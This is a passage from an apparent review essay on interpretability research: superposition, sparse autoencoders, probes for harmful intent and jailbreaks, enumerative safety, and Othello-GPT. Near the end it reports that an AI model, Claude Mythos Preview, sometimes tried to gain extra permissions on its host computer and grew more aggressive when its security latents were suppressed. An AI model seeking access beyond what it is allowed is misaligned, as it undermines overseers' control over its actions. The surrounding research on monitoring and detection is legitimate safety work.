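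Ablation has the same weakness. In the pentagon, removing everything along W₁ to delete feature 1 also reduces the readings of features 3 and 4 from 1 to about 0.35, and adding the bias of −0.31 brings them almost to zero. A researcher who saw behaviour change after this ablation could easily attribute the change to the wrong feature.

One possible response is to train models without superposition. In the toy network, a penalty on large activations is enough to do this, but the network then performs worse. Language models could lose a lot of performance, since they represent people who come up less than once in a million tokens, and superposition works best for such rare features. A follow-up by Adam Jermyn, Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer suggested that in some cases a network with enough neurons might avoid superposition without performing worse. Elhage and colleagues thought that mixture-of-experts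 models, which run only some of their neurons on any given input, should have less superposition for a similar reason.

The other main response is dictionary learning, which leaves the model unchanged and searches for the overlapping directions after training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a small language model using a sparse autoencoder. Even a good dictionary doesn't solve the whole problem, because the weights between features also contain interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining one response to explaining the model in general.

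### How much of the idea was old

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition wasn't a new idea and listed many predecessors. Research on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words, had already found directions with meanings. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate senses. They then suggested that word vectors in general are built from a large stock of sparse "atoms of discourse". Gabriel Goh had extended this idea to other kinds of vectors.

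Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had shown that one can often recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list. Their results also limit how far superposition can go. A space with m dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, but features also have to be recoverable when several are active at once. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit for their network that grows only in proportion to m, though it is higher when features are rarer. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and others had developed in neuroscience, deals with the harder problem of finding the directions when nobody knows them beforehand.

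The idea closest to superposition is distributed representation, in which a brain or network represents a thing by a pattern across many neurons. The term covers two different claims. Suppose a system has to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. It could use a separate neuron for each combination, such as "red triangle". It could also use four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that each object is a pattern of two. This involves no superposition, because it splits objects into independent features and gives each feature its own neuron. Or it could use four on-off neurons, which have sixteen possible settings, and give each object its own setting. This is closer to superposition, because it packs sixteen items into four neurons and fails when two objects have to be represented at once. Elhage and colleagues thought that some influential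 early researchers used the term mainly for splitting objects into features, while others used it for something like superposition.

So a well-read neuroscientist could have described most of the idea in advance. The 2022 paper added an example in which ordinary training produced superposition and the researchers knew the true features, so they could show that superposition was more than a convenient way to describe the network. The paper also explained when to expect superposition.

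### Evidence from real models

Elhage and colleagues supported the link between their toy model and real networks with observations from vision and language models. In InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons and detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. If part of that layer's job is to work out whether "die" is an English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans word, its features are very sparse, and the toy model predicts a lot of mixing. These observations fit the theory, but they weren't much of a test because researchers already knew about them.

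The following year, in the study where they also found the French neuron, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in language models. Nanda told The Inside View that they found a lot of it in neurons that detect compound terms such as "social security" and "blood pressure". These features can never be active at the same position, because a single token can't be both "security" and "pressure". Elhage and colleagues had found that features were especially likely to overlap in their network when it was trained on features that never occur together. Nanda thought it "kind of embarrassing" that this was basically the first detailed case of superposition from a language model.

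He also pointed out that some packing is unavoidable. A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream with about a thousand dimensions. If "this token is 'Paris'" counts as a feature, token identities alone far outnumber the dimensions.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this kind of packing to explain scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. If many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m. In the paper's toy model, when every feature is stored and all of them overlap, the loss is therefore proportional to 1/m, almost regardless of how common the features are, so doubling the width m would halve the loss. In four families of openly available language models, the loss scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cut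 it to about 53% of its previous value.

That is close to the prediction, but it's indirect evidence. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the comparison treats tokens as the basic features and examines only the language-model head, the last step, which turns activations into predictions. The comparison doesn't show what determines the loss in the rest of the network. The survey calls for experiments that change the width or the statistics of the features and test whether interference predicts how the loss changes.

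*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. One reason it gives is that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. A network with a thousand features and a thousand neurons could give each feature a direction at right angles to the others, with no direction lined up with a neuron. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features, even though there were no more features than neurons. The review adds that the successes of dictionary learning aren't proof either, because the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

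Other recent work doubts that features overlap only because the network is short of space. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) draws on older theories of distributed representation to argue that features with related meanings may overlap because they are related, whereas the standard picture treats overlap as a nuisance. If so, a researcher who makes two steering directions perpendicular to avoid side effects may distort the concepts themselves. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this view, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings.

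*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a similar case with a toy network trained on which words occur together in internet text. When words tend to appear together, overlap between their directions can help, because the presence of one strengthens the network's reading of the others. The ReLU still suppresses most false readings. Networks trained this way formed clusters of related words and circular arrangements. Researchers had seen both in real language models, but the standard picture hadn't explained them. The 2022 paper had reported a related effect, in which correlated features end up close together when there's no room to keep them at right angles. The later result matters for anyone who wants to remove interference, since some of it may help the network.

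### Who changed their mind

Nanda is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind. He told The Inside View that "we used to think" single neurons were the right unit of analysis, and that combinations of neurons had replaced them. He also said he would probably have predicted that the toy models would fail because they were too far removed from real ones, and that he had been wrong. Hindsight usually makes people remember having been right, so his recollection is more believable than most. His mistake was about whether such a simple network could teach researchers much, and it doesn't show that he had doubted superposition itself.

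The 2020 essay from Olah's group had already defined features as directions, with single neurons as a common special case, and had proposed superposition as the reason for polysemantic neurons. No dated record shows the group changing its view, but people did start to take the problem more seriously. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy models with starting the effort to decode superposition through dictionary learning. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, but outsiders support it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, wrote that the toy models paper had inspired their early experiments with sparse autoencoders. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood also reproduced some of the paper's main results.

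Superposition is best classed as an added mechanism, because researchers already knew that neurons respond to unrelated things and the toy models explained how this can happen. The models also showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could comfortably dismiss the hypothesis if networks couldn't store more features than they have neurons. The finding also reduced confusion, because researchers could now ask how many features share a neuron and predict that rarer features would share more.

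Charbel-Raphaël's challenge is weaker here than it was for induction heads, because no behavioural test could have shown how a model's features share neurons. But the discovery is mostly about how to do interpretability. It showed that researchers were using the wrong unit of analysis, which matters little to someone who never planned to study a network's internals. There may be an exception: as superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to this vulnerability in real networks, since there are other good explanations for it.

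## Sparse autoencoders and the hope of a complete inventory of features

Because features overlap in superposition, a list of a network's neurons isn't a list of its features. Anthropic's interpretability team had hoped to avoid this problem by training models without superposition, even if they performed worse. Brian Chen, a member of the team, made models whose neurons typically activated one at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

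Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. A model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the neuron two meanings. The team gave up on this approach and worked instead on finding the features of ordinary models after training.

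### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus a constant b. Call the rebuilt version x̂. The amounts f₁ to f_M, one for each latent, come from an encoder:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Training adjusts the directions d, the weights W and the constants b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over billions of activations:

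loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the f's and lengthening the directions.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. With λ = 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours d₃ even if the network built this activation from two separate features, d₁ and d₂.

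The best value for f₃ is actually 4.5. That gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6), a squared error of 0.25 and a total loss of 4.75, which is slightly better than 5. Weak features can be lost entirely. If the activation also contained a feature of strength 0.4 in a third dimension, representing it fully would add 0.4 to the penalty, while ignoring it would add only 0.16 to the error. The SAE would therefore leave it out, so some loss of information is part of the design.

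### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One latent in the sparse autoencoder responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Anyone inspecting individual neurons would have missed it, because among the 20 texts that most activated each neuron, Arabic appeared in just one text for one neuron. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic. These effects are good evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, not on how the model uses them.

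The Arabic latent was hand-picked. To check more typical ones, Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored the interpretability of randomly selected latents and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale that went up to 14, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't come up with any interpretation.

Some latents responded to things nobody would have thought to look for. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of encoding files as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the third seemed to fire at random until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text.

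A still larger dictionary split the base64 latents further, and one of the large dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no correct number of features to find.

They also measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and comparing the damage to the model's predictions with that from deleting the layer's output. The 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to those predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. They urged caution about these figures because each further percentage point may require many more rare features.

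Neel Nanda, who had no part in the project, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results replicated. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would depend on solving a hard engineering and scaling problem. They estimated that a dictionary for one layer of a large model might have 20 billion parameters and cost more to train than the model.

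In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Some were clearly relevant to safety, including one for sycophantic praise. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with that latent turned up.

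This showed that the method could work on more than small models, which many people had doubted, but the researchers said that the dictionary was incomplete. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader welcomed the result but objected to the latents' names. According to these notes, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes only the strongest activations. Someone who relied on a latent named "deception" to inspect a model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion whether or not the latent was active.

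### Why 95% of a model may not be enough

The biggest hope for these dictionaries is enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature and show that none is dangerous. Superposition had blocked this plan for neurons in 2022, and the new version uses latents instead.

A list of features has to be nearly complete to support a claim about what a model will never do. The 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues focused largely on how complete it must be. One participant proposed scoring an explanation by substituting it for the real model and measuring how well it predicts text. A score of 100% matches the real model, and 0% matches a crude predictor that uses only the frequencies of words or pairs of words. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below about 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check his numbers.

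For example, suppose the crude predictor has a loss of 7.0, GPT-3.5 has 2.1 and GPT-4 has 2.0 (these numbers are invented). The gap between the two GPT models is then 2% of the full 5-point range. Most of the range comes from spelling, grammar and common facts, which much weaker models also know. An explanation that recovers 90% of the range would have a loss of 2.5, which is worse than GPT-3.5's. It could explain GPT-4's harmless abilities very well and still leave out the ones that made the model worth worrying about.

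A more hopeful participant called this argument compelling but had two replies. The first was that GPT-4 probably improves on GPT-3.5 by getting a few crucial things right, rather than by being 1% better at everything, and an explanation might cover exactly those things. The second was that some of the missing performance may be an artefact of the measurement, because replacing part of a network disturbs the rest of it. The sceptic agreed that the explanation might cover the important parts, but said the score doesn't show whether it does.

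I find the sceptic's argument stronger against enumerative safety than against interpretability in general. A partial explanation of a model can show why it refused a request, provided it covers the refusal, but it can't rule out hidden deception, which might be in the part left unexplained. The hopeful participant also accepted this. He guessed that enumerative safety would need something like 99.9%, and said he'd be surprised if an SAE could be that precise.

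There were doubts about a complete inventory within two months of *Towards Monosemanticity*. In the same dialogue, though, the sceptic who opened it wrote that the dictionary learning results had made him more optimistic overall. He wanted to see interpretability used for something practical and compared with other methods.

### DeepMind looks for harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma models. For the first months, the team mostly tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Google DeepMind later called this a tactical mistake, because it wasn't clear what researchers could do with an error of, say, 10% that they couldn't do with 15%, even though a perfect reconstruction would be very useful.

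The team then picked a practical task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in a 2025 update on the team's research. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Some prompts used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

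The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples tested whether they would generalise, using other collections of prompts, jailbreaks absent from the training data and new kinds of harmless disguise. For instance, the training data included word counting, while the test data included requests to repeat a text in capitals.

The team had predicted that SAE probes would hold up better on this kind of test. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. If "harmful intent" is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, a probe on a handful of latents should capture it and keep working when the jailbreak changes.

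The ordinary probe was almost perfect. Its score, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

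The SAE's partial reconstructions lost information that a probe needed mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This loss matters for safety monitors because they have to work on unfamiliar prompts.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so the test could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs, though it could and did show a disadvantage. The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the best latents for telling the two groups of prompts apart had turned out to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this discovery, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut.

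Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The dictionary may lack some relevant directions, or it may represent the accidental patterns just as cleanly as the real ones, so using only a few latents offers no protection against them. They said they were more confused than before about whether even an ideal SAE should do better in this comparison.

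### Simple methods catch up

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes across many datasets. They focused on conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: few training examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods didn't consistently improve results.

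This isn't a fully independent check, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan from the DeepMind team were among its five authors. But the two lead authors were at MIT and had hoped for the opposite result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but that the advantage disappeared once the researchers searched hard for a strong simple method.

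The advantage of sparse autoencoders over ordinary probes disappeared even for finding flaws in data. One latent judged whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known dataset, because many of those labels were wrong. But researchers can also find such errors by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, got a similar result when it compared the two kinds of probe on deceptive behaviour. They also report an exception from an Anthropic study on detecting misuse of biology, where SAE probes had a slight advantage, apparently because they could pick up evidence from anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni's team found that a type of probe that also searches the whole text can usually match this.

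These contests measure usefulness, but a dictionary that lost all of them could still be an accurate inventory. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested accuracy directly, using artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. As the example with d₃ shows, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features, so good reconstruction is poor evidence for a good inventory. The 7–9% figure isn't an estimate for Claude or Gemma, because artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways.

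### A change of plan

In the 2025 update, Smith and colleagues explained that the harmful-intent test was only one reason the DeepMind team cut back its SAE research. Other groups had reported similarly poor results for steering and for removing knowledge from a model, and the few clear successes involved fairly artificial tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a case where they outperform other methods, and suspected that the whole field had invested too much in SAEs.

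Later in 2025 the team named its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and measure progress on it with a proxy task on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only when those fail. Google DeepMind still described ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but it wanted that work judged by its results on tasks too, a standard it expected to be controversial.

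In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. Progress began when the team stopped asking whether it was on the way to fully decomposing the model and started asking what it could do with the technique. He found SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but said simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

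Nanda is the clearest case of someone who became more optimistic about SAEs and then less so. He replicated the first results in 2023, and his team spent most of the next year on the method before moving to other work. What they chose to work on is unusually good evidence of the reversal, although it concerned the value of a tool and came from the tool's poor results at tasks. Linear probes also read activations, so the result favours a way of looking inside models that takes fewer resources than SAEs, rather than studying behaviour alone.

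### The dispute in 2026

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons used tasks suited to probes. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and credits SAEs with revealing, for instance, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The two sides disagree about how much such discoveries are worth and whether methods that take fewer resources would have led to them too.

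People who want full reverse engineering also have a reason to be patient. Smith and colleagues conceded that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from one that better training would fix. They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training loss that had made substantial progress on some known defects. But Google DeepMind sees no sign that the reconstruction error is going away. Ngo's case for interpretability doesn't depend on how these disputes are resolved, since he never expected a young science to be justified by its applications.

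A 2026 review of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten described the excitement of 2023 as giving way to confusion, partly because different teams got different dictionaries from the same model. But Anthropic kept using SAEs. The review described how the company used one to examine Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts.

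Anthropic tried the obvious remedy of suppressing those latents, and the model became more aggressive. Its representation of a security risk had apparently been restraining its behavior. A larger dictionary wouldn't solve this problem for enumerative safety, because an inspector with a complete and correctly labelled list could still have marked these latents as dangerous and removed a safeguard.

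Some newer methods don't use a dictionary of features. One is the activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English, which Anthropic also used on Mythos. Its descriptions might help an auditor find out that a model has detected something suspicious. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, the verbalizer is itself a black box, and its descriptions may be guesses. Because nobody knows how it produces them, it can't provide the science of minds that Bushnaq wanted.

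## Othello-GPT: does a next-move predictor represent the board?

Linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all depend on the idea that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations. In late 2022, a small network trained on the board game Othello looked like a counterexample. Researchers had trained it to study a different dispute, about whether models that predict sequences represent anything beyond the sequence.

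Language models are trained only to predict the next token. Sceptics argued that a model could get good at this by memorising "surface statistics", which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the text. The paper cites a philosophical version of the argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and a mathematical one by William Merrill and colleagues. Whether models rely on such correlations matters in practice because the correlations may not hold outside the training data.

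Earlier studies had hinted that models do more than this. One found that a language model's activations for colour words roughly matched the geometry of colour space. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model on lists of chess moves. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the pieces, but the researchers didn't look for a representation of the board inside the model.

### A network that never saw a board

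In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are, but working out their colours takes more computation.

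Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four filled at the start. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and training didn't reward it for winning. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

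The network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random ones. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%.

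They then trained linear probes and non-linear probes (small networks with one hidden layer) to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Othello-GPT | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
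| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probe recovered almost the whole board from the trained networks, but it might have computed the board from a record of the moves stored there. It failed on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this, but training could have made the record easier to decode.

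Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's representation of the board. They picked one square and adjusted the activations, step by step, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the old board from unedited activations. If the edited board had nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

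Across 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game can reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is harder to explain with surface statistics, because the training games contained no such positions.

### Mine and theirs

The linear representation hypothesis, which goes back to Tomas Mikolov's work on word vectors, holds that features are directions. Othello-GPT seemed to violate it, because the edits suggested that the network used its representation of the board, yet no linear probe could find that representation. Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a truly non-linear representation would have contradicted many of his beliefs and made him notably more pessimistic about interpretability.

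In 2023 Nanda spent a weekend looking inside the network and noticed neurons that fired only on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was about to play, and to the opposite colours when white was. In both cases, the neuron detects an opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's own disc on E2. It also seemed to require that C0 be empty (his numbering starts at zero). These three squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move. If the network represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than "black" and "white", it needs only one pattern for both players instead of two.

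A single occupied square shows why this makes a linear probe for black fail. Suppose the network stores z, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores t, which is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| Disc | Player to move | t | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | +1 | −1 |
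| White | White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe computes a score az + bt + c, with fixed a, b and c, and outputs "black" if the score is positive. The two black rows score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two white rows score −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c. A correct probe needs a positive total for black and a negative one for white, so no choice of a, b and c works. A non-linear probe can multiply z by t, which gives +1 for black and −1 for white in every row. Nanda suspected that the original probe had learned something like this. A linear probe for "mine" only needs z.

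Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically. At their best layers, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly as mine, yours or empty, but only 75.0% as black, white or empty. The non-linear probe for black and white reached 98.7%. A simpler edit, adding one vector per layer in the "mine" or "yours" direction, reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the original step-by-step method. They also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

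### A prediction that could have failed

Researchers can illustrate the linear representation hypothesis by picking a likely feature, such as French text, and finding a direction for it. They could find such examples even if half of a network's features were non-linear, because linear probes detect the linear features and miss the rest.

Othello-GPT was a better test of the linear representation hypothesis because Li and colleagues hadn't chosen the board for its linearity, and their first result went against the hypothesis. The hypothesis could still be right only if the network contained simpler linear features from which the probe was computing the colours. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had made this prediction in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who thought the representation was non-linear. If a long search had found no such features, that would have been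 evidence for Wattenberg's view.

The linear probe's success is unlikely to be just the result of trying ways of relabelling the board until one worked, because the relabelling depends only on whose turn it is, applies to all 64 squares and also predicted the effect of the edits. Still, the result comes from one network playing one game, and Nanda called it moderate evidence about models in general.

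A recent reanalysis supports the main result. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compares probes with a baseline that uses only who placed each disc and ignores flips. This baseline labels 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, compared with 74% for the linear probe. The linear probe's partial success was therefore not evidence that the network tracked flips. When the labels are instead mine, theirs and empty, the baseline gets 81% of squares right and the linear probe gets 99%.

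Garg applied the same check to claims about language models, including one by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that models represent the truth of a statement along a direction. On statements comparing the sizes of numbers, a classifier using only the wording predicts truth with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success there is weak evidence for the claim. But when Garg trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording-only classifier did no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97%. At least some linear features in language models therefore pass a test similar to the one in Othello.

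### A board assembled from local rules

Finding a representation of the board doesn't explain how the network computes it. A programmer would update the board after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a training programme under Nanda, proposed that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

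One such rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The team also found 610 neurons that each detect patterns making one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and these neurons covered 75.2% of them almost perfectly. With a looser standard of accuracy, the figure rose to 90.6%.

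The network uses these rules of thumb to compute a representation of the board, which it then uses in turn. This weakens the case for the sceptics, even though a long list of such rules resembles surface statistics. One commenter on the report added that any program looks like a mass of unrelated local checks when it runs in parallel, and asked instead whether the rules have a short common description. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, offers some evidence that they do. It fits many rules to one template, in which a certain number of discs need flipping in a given direction from a given square before the line ends. The 2024 team thought a compact algorithm unlikely but hadn't ruled one out.

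Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. This becomes more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

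### Two routes to the same position

A network can also contain a readable board and still treat identical positions differently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why checking that the next move is legal isn't enough to detect this. They imagine Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random would choose a legal one in more than 99% of positions, despite keeping no record of the board.

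"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two tests that look further ahead than the next move. In the compression test, two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different positions, and the model should allow continuations that are legal in only one position after the sequence that leads there, but not after the other. Neither test requires access to the model's activations.

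| Othello-GPT | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the differences implied by the model that are real, and recall is the share of real differences the model captures. A perfect model would score 1 on all three measures. On these measures, the network behind the famous result passed and the championship network failed.

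Vafa and colleagues then replaced 10% of each network's moves at random with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship network. The compression test may be a little unfair to the championship network, since players who reach the same position by different routes may have different habits, and those habits could help predict their moves. But such differences can't explain why the network made illegal moves after the replacements.

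Vafa and colleagues conclude that models learn more of the underlying structure from random data than from real data. But the random set contained nearly 180 times as many games, so quantity alone could explain the difference. Their models of Manhattan taxi routes give another reason for caution about probes. For a model trained on shortest routes, a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the compression score was only 0.10. When they randomly replaced 1% of the model's turns with other valid ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

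They also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model can solve a task without representing it coherently.

### What alignment researchers took from it

Later work has mostly extended the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty also work on networks trained on several variants of the rules at once. These results make it less likely that the Othello-GPT finding was a fluke, but all the models were trained on a board game.

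Nanda gave reasons not to assume that models trained on ordinary text form similar representations. Representing the board takes about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, or two per square, unless superposition reduces that number. Using that much capacity makes sense when the network's whole task is to predict legal moves. A language model whose training text occasionally includes chess games can use methods that need less capacity, such as looking up where a piece last moved.

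There is little sign that the result changed alignment researchers' views of what models can do. Nanda wrote that he was already convinced that predicting the next token could produce a world model, and that talking to a language model made it obvious that the model had learned more than correlations. One reader of his post became slightly more inclined to think that text alone can teach a model about the world. For people like these, the result mainly confirmed what they already thought and gave them a very good example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls it the best-known case. Committed sceptics could accept that a small network can represent a board and still doubt that language models represent the world.

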